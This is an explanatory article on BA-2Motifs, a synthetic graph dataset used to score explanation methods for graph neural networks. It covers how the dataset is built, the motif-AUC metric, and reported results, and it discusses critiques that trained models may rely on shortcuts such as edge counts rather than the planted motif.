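# BA-2Motifs: a synthetic benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks

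## How BA-2Motifs is built and how explanations are scored on it

BA-2Motifs is a set of 1,000 small artificial graphs, each made of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), that researchers use to test methods for explaining graph neural networks. Every graph consists of a random network with one of two small shapes attached, either a ring of five nodes or a five-node "house". The task is to classify the whole graph by the shape it contains. Since the shape alone decides the label, researchers can check whether an explanation method identifies that shape as the part of the graph behind a model's prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced both the dataset and an explanation method called PGExplainer.

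### The model and the explainer

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies nodes or whole graphs by passing messages along edges. Each node starts with a short list of numbers, its features. Each layer computes a message for every edge from the current numbers at its two ends. It then combines the messages from each node's neighbours, for instance by adding them up, and computes new numbers for the node from the combined message and the old numbers. After one layer, a node's numbers depend on its direct neighbours, and after three layers they depend on everything within three steps but nothing further away.

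This gives a list of numbers for each node, but the task requires one answer per graph, so a readout combines all the node representations into one for the whole graph. Luo and colleagues used three layers with 20 numbers per node and a maximum readout, which keeps the largest value found at any node for each of the 20 positions. A last layer then turns the graph's numbers into probabilities for the two classes. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a three-layer model for the same dataset with a sum readout, which adds the values over all nodes. Both models classified every test graph correctly, so the classification task is easy.

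An explainer scores the edges or nodes of an input graph by their importance to a GNN's prediction. The best-known early explainer is *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019). It takes a trained network and one of its predictions, and returns a small subgraph and a small subset of the node features. To find the subgraph, it gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, then tunes the weights so that the network still gives a high probability to the predicted class, while a penalty keeps the total weight small. It drops edges that end up with low weights. PGExplainer also produces a weight for every edge, but it trains a second network to do so. For scoring purposes, an explanation on BA-2Motifs is therefore a list with one number per edge.

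The idea of planting shapes in random graphs also came from Ying and colleagues. Their BA-Shapes is a single graph with a 300-node random base, 80 attached houses and some extra random edges. The GNN has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node rings to a binary tree in the same way. Both datasets label individual nodes. Luo and colleagues adapted the design to whole graphs, with one shape and one label per graph.

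### Building one graph of each class

The "BA" in the name stands for Barabási–Albert. A BA graph is a random graph grown one node at a time, in which new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many edges. The *barabasi_albert_graph* function in NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, takes as parameters the final number of nodes and the number of edges each new node adds.

The counts suggest that the base graph in BA-2Motifs has 20 nodes and that each new node adds one edge. The routine starts with two nodes joined by an edge, then links a third node to one of them. The fourth node links to an existing node with probability proportional to the number of links that node already has, which is 1/2 for the node with two links and 1/4 for each of the others. The routine continues until there are 20 nodes, with 19 edges from the first edge and the 18 added nodes. Because each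 new node adds only one edge, no loop can form, so the base is a tree.

The planted motif is a small shape, either a cycle or a house, that decides the label. The cycle has five nodes and five edges. The house is a square with a triangular roof, and has five nodes and six edges. *QGShap* (2025) points out that the house is also a five-node cycle with one additional edge. The outline of the house is the cycle, and the edge between the square and the roof is the additional one. A single edge joins the motif to the base.

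- Cycle graph: 19 base edges + 5 motif edges + 1 joining edge = 25 edges.
- House graph: 19 base edges + 6 motif edges + 1 joining edge = 26 edges.

Graphs in both classes have 25 nodes. The classes differ in the shape of the motif and by one edge in total, so a classifier could learn from either difference.

Every node in BA-2Motifs has the same features, ten values of 0.1, according to *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026). A GNN therefore has to learn to classify the graphs from their pattern of edges.

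### Versions under the same name

Published descriptions of BA-2Motifs disagree on several points, starting with the number of graphs. The paper that introduced the dataset gives 800 in its text and 1,000 in its table of statistics. The file in circulation has 1,000, according to *torch_geometric.datasets.BA2MotifDataset*, the manual page for the copy of the official data in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library. The later journal version by Luo, Zhao and colleagues, *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, also gives 1,000 in its text. The 800 may be a slip for the size of the training set, since the original experiments used 80% of the data for training.

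Some sources count each edge once and others count it twice. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.ba2motif_dataset* reads edges from a matrix in which every link appears in both directions, so its average of about 51 edges corresponds to 25.5 links, the average expected from the recipe for two classes of equal size. The founding paper's total of 51,392 edges, counted the same way, is 392 too high, or 196 extra links over 1,000 graphs. Two papers from 2026, *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* and the one by Villia and colleagues, report averages slightly below 25.5, a difference of ten or twenty links over the whole dataset.

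Some versions of BA-2Motifs differ by design. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) uses a custom set whose graphs average 23.70 nodes and 48.40 edges. If each edge is counted in both directions, these averages exactly match the usual recipe with base trees that average 18.7 nodes.

PyTorch Geometric's manual gives a short recipe for making variants, which starts from a base of 25 nodes. The code in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.explainer_dataset* adds the motif's nodes to that base, so the recipe produces graphs of 30 nodes. Users who take 25 as the size of the finished graph could easily make larger graphs than they intended.

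The base may also not be a single tree. In the copy of the library's random-graph code at Debian's *File: random.py*, the code adds each new node to the list of candidates before choosing which node to link it to, so a node can link to itself. The code later deletes these self-links. With 25 nodes and one edge per new node, this removes about 1.6 edges on average, and only about 18% of the bases are connected.

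| Version | Nodes per graph | Links per graph, each counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, table of statistics | 25 | 25.7 |
| PyTorch Geometric, released file | 25 | about 25.5 |
| *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* | 25 | 25.48 |
| Villia and colleagues | 25 | 25.49 |
| *B-cos GNNs*, custom set | 23.7 | 24.2, if the paper counts both directions |
| PyTorch Geometric, recipe for variants | 30 | about 28.9 expected |

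Papers also differ in which class they label 0 and which they label 1. Luo and colleagues gave the house label 0 and the cycle label 1, and *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) does the same. Villia and colleagues and *QGShap* reverse the labels. Swapping the labels changes neither a model's accuracy nor an explainer's overall score, but a reader who compares results for "class 0" across papers may be comparing houses with cycles.

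In the copy of BA-2Motifs used for *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, the first 500 graphs belong to one class and the last 500 to the other, so training on the first 800 without shuffling would leave only one class for testing. The paper avoids this by taking 400 training graphs from each half.

The constant node features also differ between papers, though none of the versions helps to tell one node from another. The journal version by Luo and colleagues describes ten values of 1 for each node, Villia and colleagues use ten values of 0.1, and *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* uses a single 1.

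### The motif mask and the score

Scoring an explanation requires knowing which edges belong to the planted motif. The motif mask records this by marking each edge 1 if it is inside the motif and 0 if it is outside. The official file contains only the links, features and labels, so users have to produce the mask themselves. This is not hard for graphs that follow the recipe. Their base is a tree connected to the motif by only one edge, so the motif's edges are exactly the ones that lie on a closed loop.

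The joining edge touches the motif but isn't part of either shape, so its label is a matter of convention. PyTorch Geometric's generator labels it 0, which gives every graph 20 edges outside the motif and five or six inside.

Ying and colleagues had treated explanation as a yes-or-no classification of edges, and Luo and colleagues followed them. The mask supplies the correct answers and the explainer's weights serve as the predictions. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a set of scores separates two groups. The motif AUC has a simple meaning: it is the chance that an explainer scores a random motif edge above a random other edge, with ties counted as half. As a formula:

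Motif AUC = (pairs in which the motif edge scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (motif edges × other edges)

A graph with the cycle motif has 5 motif edges and 20 others, so there are 5 × 20 = 100 pairs of one motif edge and one non-motif edge. Suppose an explainer ranks four motif edges at the top and the fifth below five non-motif edges. The top four each rank above all 20 non-motif edges, which gives 80 correctly ordered pairs, and the fifth ranks above the remaining 15. In total, 95 of the 100 pairs are correctly ordered, so the motif AUC is 0.95.

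Another measure is top-K precision, the share of motif edges among the K highest-ranked edges, with K set to the number of edges in the motif. In the example, K is 5 and four of the top five edges belong to the cycle, so the precision is 4/5. AUC depends on how far below the top K the missing motif edge ranks, but precision does not. If that edge dropped from tenth place to last, the AUC would fall from 0.95 to 0.80, and if it rose to sixth, the AUC would be 0.99. The precision would be 4/5 in both cases. A drawing of the top five edges can therefore lack one side of the ring even when the AUC is 0.95. Luo and colleagues used the top K edges only to draw their example explanations, and reported AUC as the score.

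An explainer that gives every edge the same weight has an AUC of exactly 0.5, because every pair of edges is a tie, and random weights also average 0.5. The average top-K precision of random weights is much lower, at 5/25 (0.20) for a cycle graph and 6/26 (about 0.23) for a house graph, so a precision of 0.5 is well above chance.

Storing each link in both directions doesn't change the AUC as long as both copies get the same weight, since the number of correctly ranked pairs and the total number of pairs grow by the same factor. An evaluator may compute the AUC for each graph and average the results, or pool the edges of all graphs and compute it once. These methods can give different scores because the pooled version also compares motif edges in one graph with outside edges in another. An explainer that ranks the edges within every graph perfectly can therefore still have a pooled AUC below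 1 if its weights run higher in some graphs than in others.

Motif AUC and top-K precision both measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people regard as the right answer, in this case the planted motif. Neither measures faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation shows what the trained model relied on, because neither calculation uses the model.

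## The case for scoring explanations against a planted motif

Researchers who score explanations by motif AUC argue that the model can be left out of the calculation because of how the graphs are generated. The same random process produces the base graph in both classes, and the node features are constant, so neither carries information about the label. A classifier that labels unseen graphs correctly must therefore rely on something the motif changes, and an explainer that ranks base edges highest has missed it.

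The classifiers get the labels right. Luo and colleagues used an 80/10/10 split into training, validation and test sets, and BA-2Motifs was the only one of their six datasets on which the GNN had perfect accuracy on all three sets. Random guessing would label all 100 test graphs correctly about once in 10^30 attempts.

Real data seldom allow a comparable check. Luo and colleagues also used MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. They treated two chemical groups, NH2 and NO2, as the motifs of the mutagenic molecules, and scored explanations only on those molecules because the other class has no known motif. Their GNN also misclassified 13% of the test molecules, so a poor explanation could reflect a poor model. For three other molecular datasets, *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* reports only classification results,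 because nobody has marked the correct explanations.

The small graphs of BA-2Motifs also make exact computation possible. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023) explains a prediction by scoring walks, the routes information takes between nodes through the layers. Scoring every walk would take over 3,000 years on a network of 1,000 people, but it took about 16 seconds on BA-2Motifs, so the researchers could compare their fast approximate search with the true ranking of walks. They also gave each edge the score of the best walk through it, and found all the motif edges sooner than GNNExplainer and several gradient methods.

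Because the label depends on the motif, the creators of BA-2Motifs concluded that the model uses the motif, and the benchmark's users generally do the same. Faber and colleagues (2021) dispute this inference.

### The founding experiment

GNNExplainer tunes a new set of edge weights for every graph. Luo and colleagues wanted an explainer that learns from many graphs and can then explain a new one without further tuning. PGExplainer does this by training one small network.

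1. The trained GNN supplies 20 numbers for each node. For each edge, PGExplainer joins the lists at its two ends and feeds the resulting 40 numbers to the small network, which returns a single number, ω.
2. The sigmoid function, σ(ω) = 1/(1 + e^−ω), turns ω into the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation. An ω of 2 gives a probability of 0.88.
3. PGExplainer draws a random subgraph from these probabilities, treating each edge as independent of the others.
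4. The GNN classifies the sampled subgraph, and PGExplainer compares the result with the GNN's prediction for the full graph. It then adjusts the small network to bring the two closer.

Sampling is necessary because a graph with 25 edges has about 34 million possible subgraphs. But an edge that is either in or out gives training nothing to adjust gradually, so PGExplainer gives each sampled edge a weight between 0 and 1:

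weight = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ)

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches 0, the weights approach 0 or 1, a yes-or-no choice. With ω = 2 and ε = 0.5, for example, the weight is 0.60 at τ = 5 and 0.73 at τ = 2. Luo and colleagues found that fairly high temperatures worked well, and they lowered τ from 5 to 2 during training.

The comparison in step 4 uses cross-entropy:

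loss = −Σ P(class | full graph) × log P(class | sampled graph)

The sum runs over the two classes, and PGExplainer adds up the result over samples and graphs. Suppose the GNN gives "house" a probability of 0.99 on the full graph. A sample on which it gives 0.90 has a loss of 0.13, and one on which it gives 0.50 has a loss of 0.69. The objective also includes a penalty on large explanations and an entropy penalty that pushes edge weights towards 0 or 1. Their coefficients were 0.05 and 1.0, respectively.

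This objective doesn't include the motif mask. PGExplainer learns only from the GNN's internal representations and outputs, so when it gives the motif the highest weights, it has found the motif through the model. This is probably the best reason to take a high motif AUC seriously.

Luo and colleagues compared PGExplainer with GNNExplainer and three other baselines. The first measured how sensitive the GNN's training objective was to each edge. The second computed a gradient score for each node and averaged the scores at the two ends of an edge. The third used attention weights as importance scores. This required training a separate GNN with attention layers, so it explained a different model.

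PGExplainer, averaged over ten runs, had the highest AUC on every dataset. Its largest relative gain over GNNExplainer in graph classification was 24.7%. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, GNNExplainer's AUC in that comparison was at most 0.80. PGExplainer was also up to 108 times faster on new graphs, not counting its training time.

Holdijk and colleagues published a replication of PGExplainer through the ML Reproducibility Challenge 2020. *B-cos GNNs* cites it and the paper by Faber and colleagues for "known instabilities of this benchmark". Later scores also vary a lot from run to run. *TopInG* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists a motif AUC of 0.674 for GNNExplainer and 0.846 for PGExplainer. The standard deviation for PGExplainer is 0.091, so one training run could easily score 0.76 and the next 0.93.

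The relative gain in these figures is 25.6%, which is close to the original claim but only weakly supports it. On another dataset, Xin and colleagues' figures for older methods match those in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* almost to the last digit. Both papers may have copied them from an earlier one, and the BA-2Motifs figures could also come from there.

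### Scores close to the ceiling

Much of the recent work on BA-2Motifs concerns self-explainable GNNs, which select a subgraph as their explanation while making the prediction. GSAT, from 2022, is a common reference point. Its first part gives every edge a score between 0 and 1, and its second part multiplies each message by its edge's score when classifying the graph. A penalty pulls all scores towards a preset value, such as 0.7, so an edge's score moves far from that value only if that helps classification.

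Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, tested GSAT and three other self-explainable GNNs on BA-2Motifs. All four had a motif AUC between 0.986 and 0.993. They used a GIN, a standard GNN that adds up the messages from neighbours, as the underlying network (the "backbone"). Other backbones give different results:

| Method and backbone | Motif AUC ± standard deviation | Source |
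|---|---|---|
| GSAT, GIN | 0.993 ± 0.005 | Tai and colleagues |
| GSAT, GIN | 0.989 ± 0.005 | Xin and colleagues |
| GSAT, GIN | 0.960 ± 0.016 | *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* |
| GSAT, CINPP | 0.911 ± 0.049 | Xin and colleagues |
| GSAT, LE | 0.861 ± 0.060 | *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* |
| GSAT, PNA | 0.823 ± 0.055 | *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* |
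| TopInG, GIN | 0.996 ± 0.006 | Xin and colleagues |
| TopInG, CINPP | 1.000 ± 0.000 | Xin and colleagues |

An AUC of 0.993 leaves very little room for improvement. In a cycle graph, it means that on average fewer than one of the 100 pairs of motif and non-motif edges is in the wrong order. Tai and colleagues proposed a correction that runs the model again on its own explanation and lowers the score of any edge whose score changed. On BA-2Motifs, the correction raised the AUC by 0.0007 to 0.0016, well below the variation between runs. On a set of real molecules, the gain reached 0.039.

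Harder synthetic data separate the methods better. Spurious-Motif attaches one of three motifs to one of three types of base graph. In its most biased version, each motif comes with a matching base in 90% of the training graphs, which can lead the model to learn the base instead of the motif. The test graphs don't have this correlation. Xin and colleagues' self-explainable GNN, TopInG, beat GSAT by 0.007 on BA-2Motifs and by 0.156 on this version of Spurious-Motif, with the same GIN backbone.

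A good score on BA-2Motifs may also not carry over to other datasets. In the same comparison, PGExplainer's AUC on a dataset of molecules with benzene rings was 0.043. An AUC that low means the explainer separated the two groups of edges almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a perfect AUC doesn't measure how far apart they are. If GSAT gave every motif edge 0.95 and every other edge 0.70, its AUC would be 1, although the explanation would barely downweight the rest of the graph. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Tai and colleagues report a sparsity of 74% (lower is more concise) for GSAT on BA-2Motifs, while the motif has only 20% to 23% of the edges.

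A high AUC also does not guarantee a working classifier. When Xin and colleagues removed one of TopInG's penalties, its accuracy on BA-2Motifs fell to 53%, barely above chance, yet its motif AUC was still 0.932. The argument for the benchmark assumes an accurate model, so papers should report accuracy alongside motif AUC.

### Why GSAT scores 0.99 in one paper and 0.57 in another

*B-cos GNNs* reports a much lower explanation accuracy for GSAT, 0.57, although GSAT again classified every test graph correctly. The paper introduces its own self-explainable GNN, which scored 0.84. The layers of this GNN respond weakly to any input that does not align with their learned weights. For a given graph, the whole network reduces to a single matrix multiplied by the node features, so its output is an exact sum of contributions from the nodes.

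Part of the gap comes from the metric. Because the new model scores nodes, the paper evaluates all methods on nodes, using the Jaccard index. This is the number of motif nodes among the five highest-ranked nodes, divided by the number of nodes that are in the motif, the top five, or both. Four correct nodes give 4/6, or 0.67, and three give 3/7, or 0.43. A mean of 0.57 therefore suggests that GSAT usually found three or four of the five motif nodes, which is a top-K precision of 0.6 to 0.8.

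The paper also reports an AUC over nodes, and GSAT reached only 0.80 on that too. This measure works much like motif AUC, except that the published formula gives no credit for ties, so the Jaccard index cannot be the whole explanation. Three other things differ from the test by Tai and colleagues:

- GSAT scores edges, so a comparison on nodes requires converting its scores.
- The graphs come from the paper's custom version of BA-2Motifs, in which each node's features give its number of links instead of a constant.
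- The researchers retrained GSAT with their own four-layer GIN, and could not match its published accuracy on every dataset.

The retraining could matter a great deal. In *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, GSAT's motif AUC fell from 0.960 to 0.823 when a four-layer PNA backbone replaced the two-layer GIN, though both versions classified every graph correctly. Each extra layer can let nodes further from the motif pick up information about it, which might blur the edge scores. Depth is a plausible cause of the low scores in both papers, but neither paper varied depth alone. Scoring one trained GSAT model with both metrics would show how much of the gap is due to the metric.

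The set-up also affects which method looks better. *B-cos GNNs* reports similar node AUCs for GNNExplainer and GSAT, 0.82 and 0.80, while Xin and colleagues found a gap of more than 0.3 between them on edges. Node AUC also leaves less room for improvement than the Jaccard index, since the new model in *B-cos GNNs* reached 0.96 at its standard setting and came close to 1 at a stricter one.

### Counterfactual explainers and new motifs

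A counterfactual explainer looks for a small change to the graph that makes the GNN predict a different class. It outputs a list of edges to add or remove, so motif AUC does not apply, but the motif can still show whether the changes are in the right place. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this as "motif proximity", the share of changed edges that connect to the motif.

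DR-CFGNN removes edges from the part of the graph that another explainer marks as important, then adds edges using a network trained to predict missing links. On BA-2Motifs, it scored 0.88 to 0.90 for motif proximity and made fewer than two changes per graph on average. The other methods scored between 0.27 and 0.60. One of them, D4Explainer, changed an average of 37 edges per graph, although the graphs have only 25 or 26 edges.

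The same group made three variants of the dataset, which Villia and colleagues describe in their comparison of counterfactual explainers:

- **BA-3Motifs** adds a class whose motif is a five-node clique, in which every node links to every other.
- **BA-4Motifs** has four classes: the cycle, the house, a four-node clique and a five-node clique.
- **BA-2Motifs-3classes** removes one edge from the motif in a third of the graphs and gives those graphs a third label, to test how explainers handle incomplete motifs.

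The broken-motif version may contain mislabeled graphs. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, so removing an edge at random turns about one in six houses into an intact cycle labeled "broken". If there are equal numbers of broken houses and broken cycles, this would affect about 28 of the 1,000 graphs.

DR-CFGNN did not always outperform other methods when there were more classes. On BA-4Motifs, its motif proximity was 0.87 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 for CF², an older method that only removes edges. However, CF² found a counterfactual for only 61% of the graphs, while DR-CFGNN found one for 71% to 78%.

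The comparison also included a simple baseline that tries random changes, smallest first, until the prediction flips. On BA-2Motifs, it flipped the prediction for every graph by changing a single edge. Its motif proximity was 0.60, so about 40% of the changes that flipped the prediction did not touch the motif. In the broken-motif version, one edge was again enough, and about 76% of the changes did not touch the motif.

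## The case that the planted motif may not be what the model used

The planted motif determines a graph's label, but a trained model can predict every label correctly without using the whole motif. An explainer has to show what the model used, so the motif may be the wrong ground truth. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). In BA-2Motifs, more than one rule separates the two classes perfectly. If a model learned a rule that ignores part of the motif, an explainer that correctly shows this gets a lower motif AUC than one that highlights the whole motif.

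Faber and colleagues recommended synthetic data over tests that alter real graphs, but they thought the existing datasets had several pitfalls. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises these pitfalls, most of which apply to BA-2Motifs at least in part.

### Default classes and redundant evidence

A neural network usually includes bias terms, constants it adds regardless of the input, which let it treat one class as the default. If a model predicts "cycle" unless it detects a house, no edge in a cycle graph leads to that prediction. A faithful explainer may then score all 25 edges equally, which gives a motif AUC of 0.5.

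In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), including Faber and Wattenhofer, found a model that behaves this way on BA-2Motifs. To make a GNN whose decisions people can read, they trained one in which each node is always in one of a few states, then replaced each small network inside it with a decision tree. The resulting model classified every test graph correctly. In their example, the last tree counts the nodes that the second layer has marked as part of a house, and outputs "house" if there are at least five and "cycle" otherwise. The explanation for a house graph covered the whole house, but the one for a cycle graph gave high importance to only one of the five nodes in the ring.

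This result shows that a default rule is enough for perfect accuracy. It is weaker evidence about how ordinary GNNs work, because the researchers pruned branches that did not affect validation accuracy, cutting the trees from an average of 141 decision nodes to 13. If the original network had a separate test for cycles, the pruning would probably have removed it.

Redundant evidence is a problem when part of the motif is enough to identify the class. The base graph in BA-2Motifs is a tree and the other motif is a five-node ring, so a triangle occurs only in a house. Suppose a model detects houses by the triangle alone. A faithful explainer marks the three edges of the triangle and gives the other three motif edges the same low score as the 20 edges outside:

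- The three marked edges each rank above all 20 outside edges, which gives 60 correctly ordered pairs.
- The three unmarked motif edges each tie with all 20, which gives 60 ties, worth 30.
- The motif AUC is (60 + 30) ÷ 120 = 0.75.

If the same model treats "cycle" as the default, a faithful explainer averages 0.625 over equal numbers of houses and cycles. The example is idealised, since a GNN with constant features can't detect a triangle directly and has to infer it from the pattern of links around each node. But the same arithmetic applies to any rule that uses only half of the house's edges.

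Müller and colleagues found redundant evidence in Tree-Cycles, the dataset of six-node rings attached to a binary tree. Apart from the root, no tree node has exactly two links, so their model identified ring nodes by checking for neighbours with two links. It classified each node after two layers, before any node could have received information from the whole ring. An explanation that highlighted all six nodes would therefore have been wrong about this model.

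### Easy answers, weak models and the background

On some benchmarks, a trivial method can find the correct answers without using the model. Faber and colleagues gave the examples of picking the nodes nearest to the one being classified and ranking nodes by personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walk from that node visits each of the others. Chaszczewicz also cites a 2022 study by Amara and colleagues in which simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat more sophisticated explainers on the early synthetic datasets.

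These baselines suit datasets that label single nodes, because the motif surrounds the node being explained. BA-2Motifs labels whole graphs, but a short program could still find the motif without running the model. The motif's edges are the only ones on a closed loop, so a program that finds loops would have a motif AUC of 1 on every graph that follows the recipe, which is 0.375 higher than the faithful explainer's in the last example. PGExplainer works differently, since it learns from the GNN's outputs, but a reader could not tell this from its score alone.

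A weak model, another of the pitfalls, is rarely a problem on BA-2Motifs, because most GNNs classify every graph correctly.

The architecture can also force a model to process parts of the graph that are unrelated to the label. This happens in BA-2Motifs when the readout is a sum, because the model adds up the values of all 25 nodes, 20 of which are in the base. Edges in the base change the output even if they do not help separate the classes, so a faithful explainer may have to give them some weight.

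Faber and colleagues built three datasets to avoid these pitfalls: Infection, Community and Negative Evidence. Infection is a random directed graph in which some nodes are infected. According to *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the original task has five classes, for nodes at distance 0, 1, 2, 3, and 4 or more from the nearest infected node. The correct explanation for a node is the shortest path to it from an infected node. If two paths are equally short, a model needs only one of them, so Faber and colleagues advised scoring only nodes with a unique shortest path. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) follows this advice.

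Negative Evidence has 10 red, 10 blue and 1,980 white nodes, and the GNN classifies each white node by whether it has more red or more blue neighbours. A blue neighbour counts against a prediction of "red", so a good explanation must separate evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. The published code uses a one-layer GNN for this experiment and four layers for Infection and Community.

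No method tested did well on all three datasets. The tests covered several gradient methods and two explainers designed for graphs, including GNNExplainer. Infection and Negative Evidence both label single nodes, so neither is a direct substitute for BA-2Motifs.

### A shortcut through the number of edges

The construction of BA-2Motifs allows a rule that does not involve finding a motif at all. Every node has the same features, so suppose each node starts with the number 1. A layer that adds up the messages from neighbours gives each node its number of links. A sum readout then adds these numbers over the graph, which counts every edge twice, once at each end:

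total = 2 × number of edges

The total is 50 for every cycle graph and 52 for every house graph, so a threshold of 51 separates the classes. A mean readout also works, because every graph has 25 nodes and the averages are 2.00 and 2.08. With features of 0.1, the totals are 5.0 and 5.2. The layer must add the messages, because averaging identical features would give every node the same value.

Each edge contributes 2 to the total, wherever it is. A faithful explainer of this model would therefore score all edges equally and have a motif AUC of 0.5 on both classes, even though the model's accuracy is perfect.

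Varying the size of the base would not remove the shortcut. A model can subtract 2 from each node's number of edges and add up the results, which gives 0 for a cycle graph and 2 for a house graph, whatever the size of the base tree. Adding one edge to the base of every cycle graph would make the edge counts equal but create a loop outside the motif, which a model could learn to detect instead.

A maximum readout prevents the model from counting edges in this way. After one layer, it can pass on the highest number of edges at any single node, but not the total. That node is usually a hub in the base, and hubs are about equally large in both classes. With three layers, a node can collect information from up to three steps away, which is enough for a total only if the whole graph lies within that distance. The GNN in the original experiment by Luo and colleagues had a maximum readout, so it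 probably did not count edges. It could still have used a default class or only part of the house.

This argument is an inference from how the graphs are built, and it doesn't show that any trained model counts edges. But the rule would be easy to learn, because every graph in a class has the same number of edges.

### Evidence that some models use the second rule

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, looked for such rules in trained models. They used four synthetic datasets with two classes each, and found that the average number of links per node separates the classes perfectly in three of them, including BA-2Motifs:

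| Dataset | Task | Average links per node, first class | Average links per node, second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | Cycle or house | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| BA2grid | No motif or a 3×3 grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| GridHouse | Grid or house alone, or both together | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | Blue house or green house | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

HouseColors is the exception, since its classes differ in colour and the ranges are the same.

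The researchers trained three architectures on each dataset: GIN, GC and GESN. GIN and GC have several layers with learned weights, while GESN applies one layer repeatedly and leaves that layer's weights at their initial values. The best model of each type had perfect accuracy on every dataset.

The researchers then ran explainers that score nodes, and compared the scores with two possible answers. One was the planted motif. The other consisted of all nodes with more than three links, because these raise the average and push a graph towards the second class. The two explainers they relied on were Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the features go from a blank baseline to their actual values, and CAM, which splits the model's output into a contribution from each node. They set aside GNNExplainer because its scores were often close to random. These are the node AUCs on BA-2Motifs:

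| Architecture | Integrated Gradients, motif | Integrated Gradients, well-linked nodes | CAM, motif | CAM, well-linked nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

For GESN, the explanations from both explainers match the second answer perfectly. This is expected if GESN used the edge-count shortcut and the explainers score nodes, because each node adds its number of links to the total, so the nodes with the most links rank highest. GIN seems to have used the motif. Fontanesi and colleagues group GC with GIN, but on BA-2Motifs GC's explanations fit the second answer better with both explainers.

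This evidence is somewhat circular, because the study relies on explainers to find out what the models used, and a benchmark is meant to test whether explainers can be trusted. An explainer that favours well-linked nodes would match the second answer whatever the model had learned. This may have happened on GridHouse, where Integrated Gradients suggests that GIN used the number of links and CAM suggests that it used the motifs. The result on BA-2Motifs is more convincing because the two explainers agree about all three architectures.

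The random baseline tested by Villia and colleagues also suggests that the model may not have used the motif, since many of the single-edge changes that flipped a prediction did not touch it. Such changes would easily flip the predictions of a model that counts edges. But a new edge in the base can also create a triangle, so the same change might affect a model that detects part of a house.

### Smaller motifs in BA-Shapes

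In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) tested whether the house is the best explanation in BA-Shapes. Unlike BA-2Motifs, which labels whole graphs, BA-Shapes labels single nodes. They gave a three-layer GNN only part of the graph and measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of its prediction. If the model depends on the house, the entropy should be lower with the house than with other parts.

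For the "shoulder" nodes, where the roof meets the square, the entropy was slightly higher with the house (0.96) than with everything within the model's reach (0.93). For the bottom nodes, it was clearly lower with the house, at 0.95 against 1.16. Smaller shapes gave a stronger result. For the left shoulder nodes, the triangle or the square alone led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, with an entropy similar to that of the full house. The entropy values can't be applied to BA-2Motifs, but there too, only house graphs contain triangles and squares.

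The study also found that explanations can have a high AUC without preserving the model's predictions. GNNExplainer's AUC was 0.98 for the top nodes of the houses, but when the researchers kept only the six highest-scoring edges, the model changed its prediction for 66% of these nodes. The six edges included only 65% of the house on average, so missing motif edges may account for many of the changes.

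Himmelhuber and colleagues proposed a motif search as a remedy. For each trained model, researchers would test several candidate shapes around a node and use the one that best combines low entropy with correct predictions as the ground truth. The ground truth would then depend on the model. The method also assumes that the model's behaviour on a small piece of the graph reliably indicates how it behaves on the whole graph.

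### Repairing the dataset

Researchers who want to keep a fixed ground truth can design datasets that leave a model fewer alternatives. In BA-Neg, for example, a classifier needs both positive and negative evidence. This makes a simple default rule less useful, but a model could still use only part of the positive or negative evidence.

GraphXAI, a library of datasets and tools, includes a generator of synthetic graphs that Agarwal and colleagues designed with the pitfalls in mind. They also modified three real datasets so that each graph has only one correct explanation. Chaszczewicz notes that the explainer SubgraphX did best on the generated data, while gradient methods did best on the real data. Having only one correct explanation avoids the problem of redundant copies of a motif, but that explanation is the part of the graph that determines the label, and a model may still rely on only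 a fragment of it.

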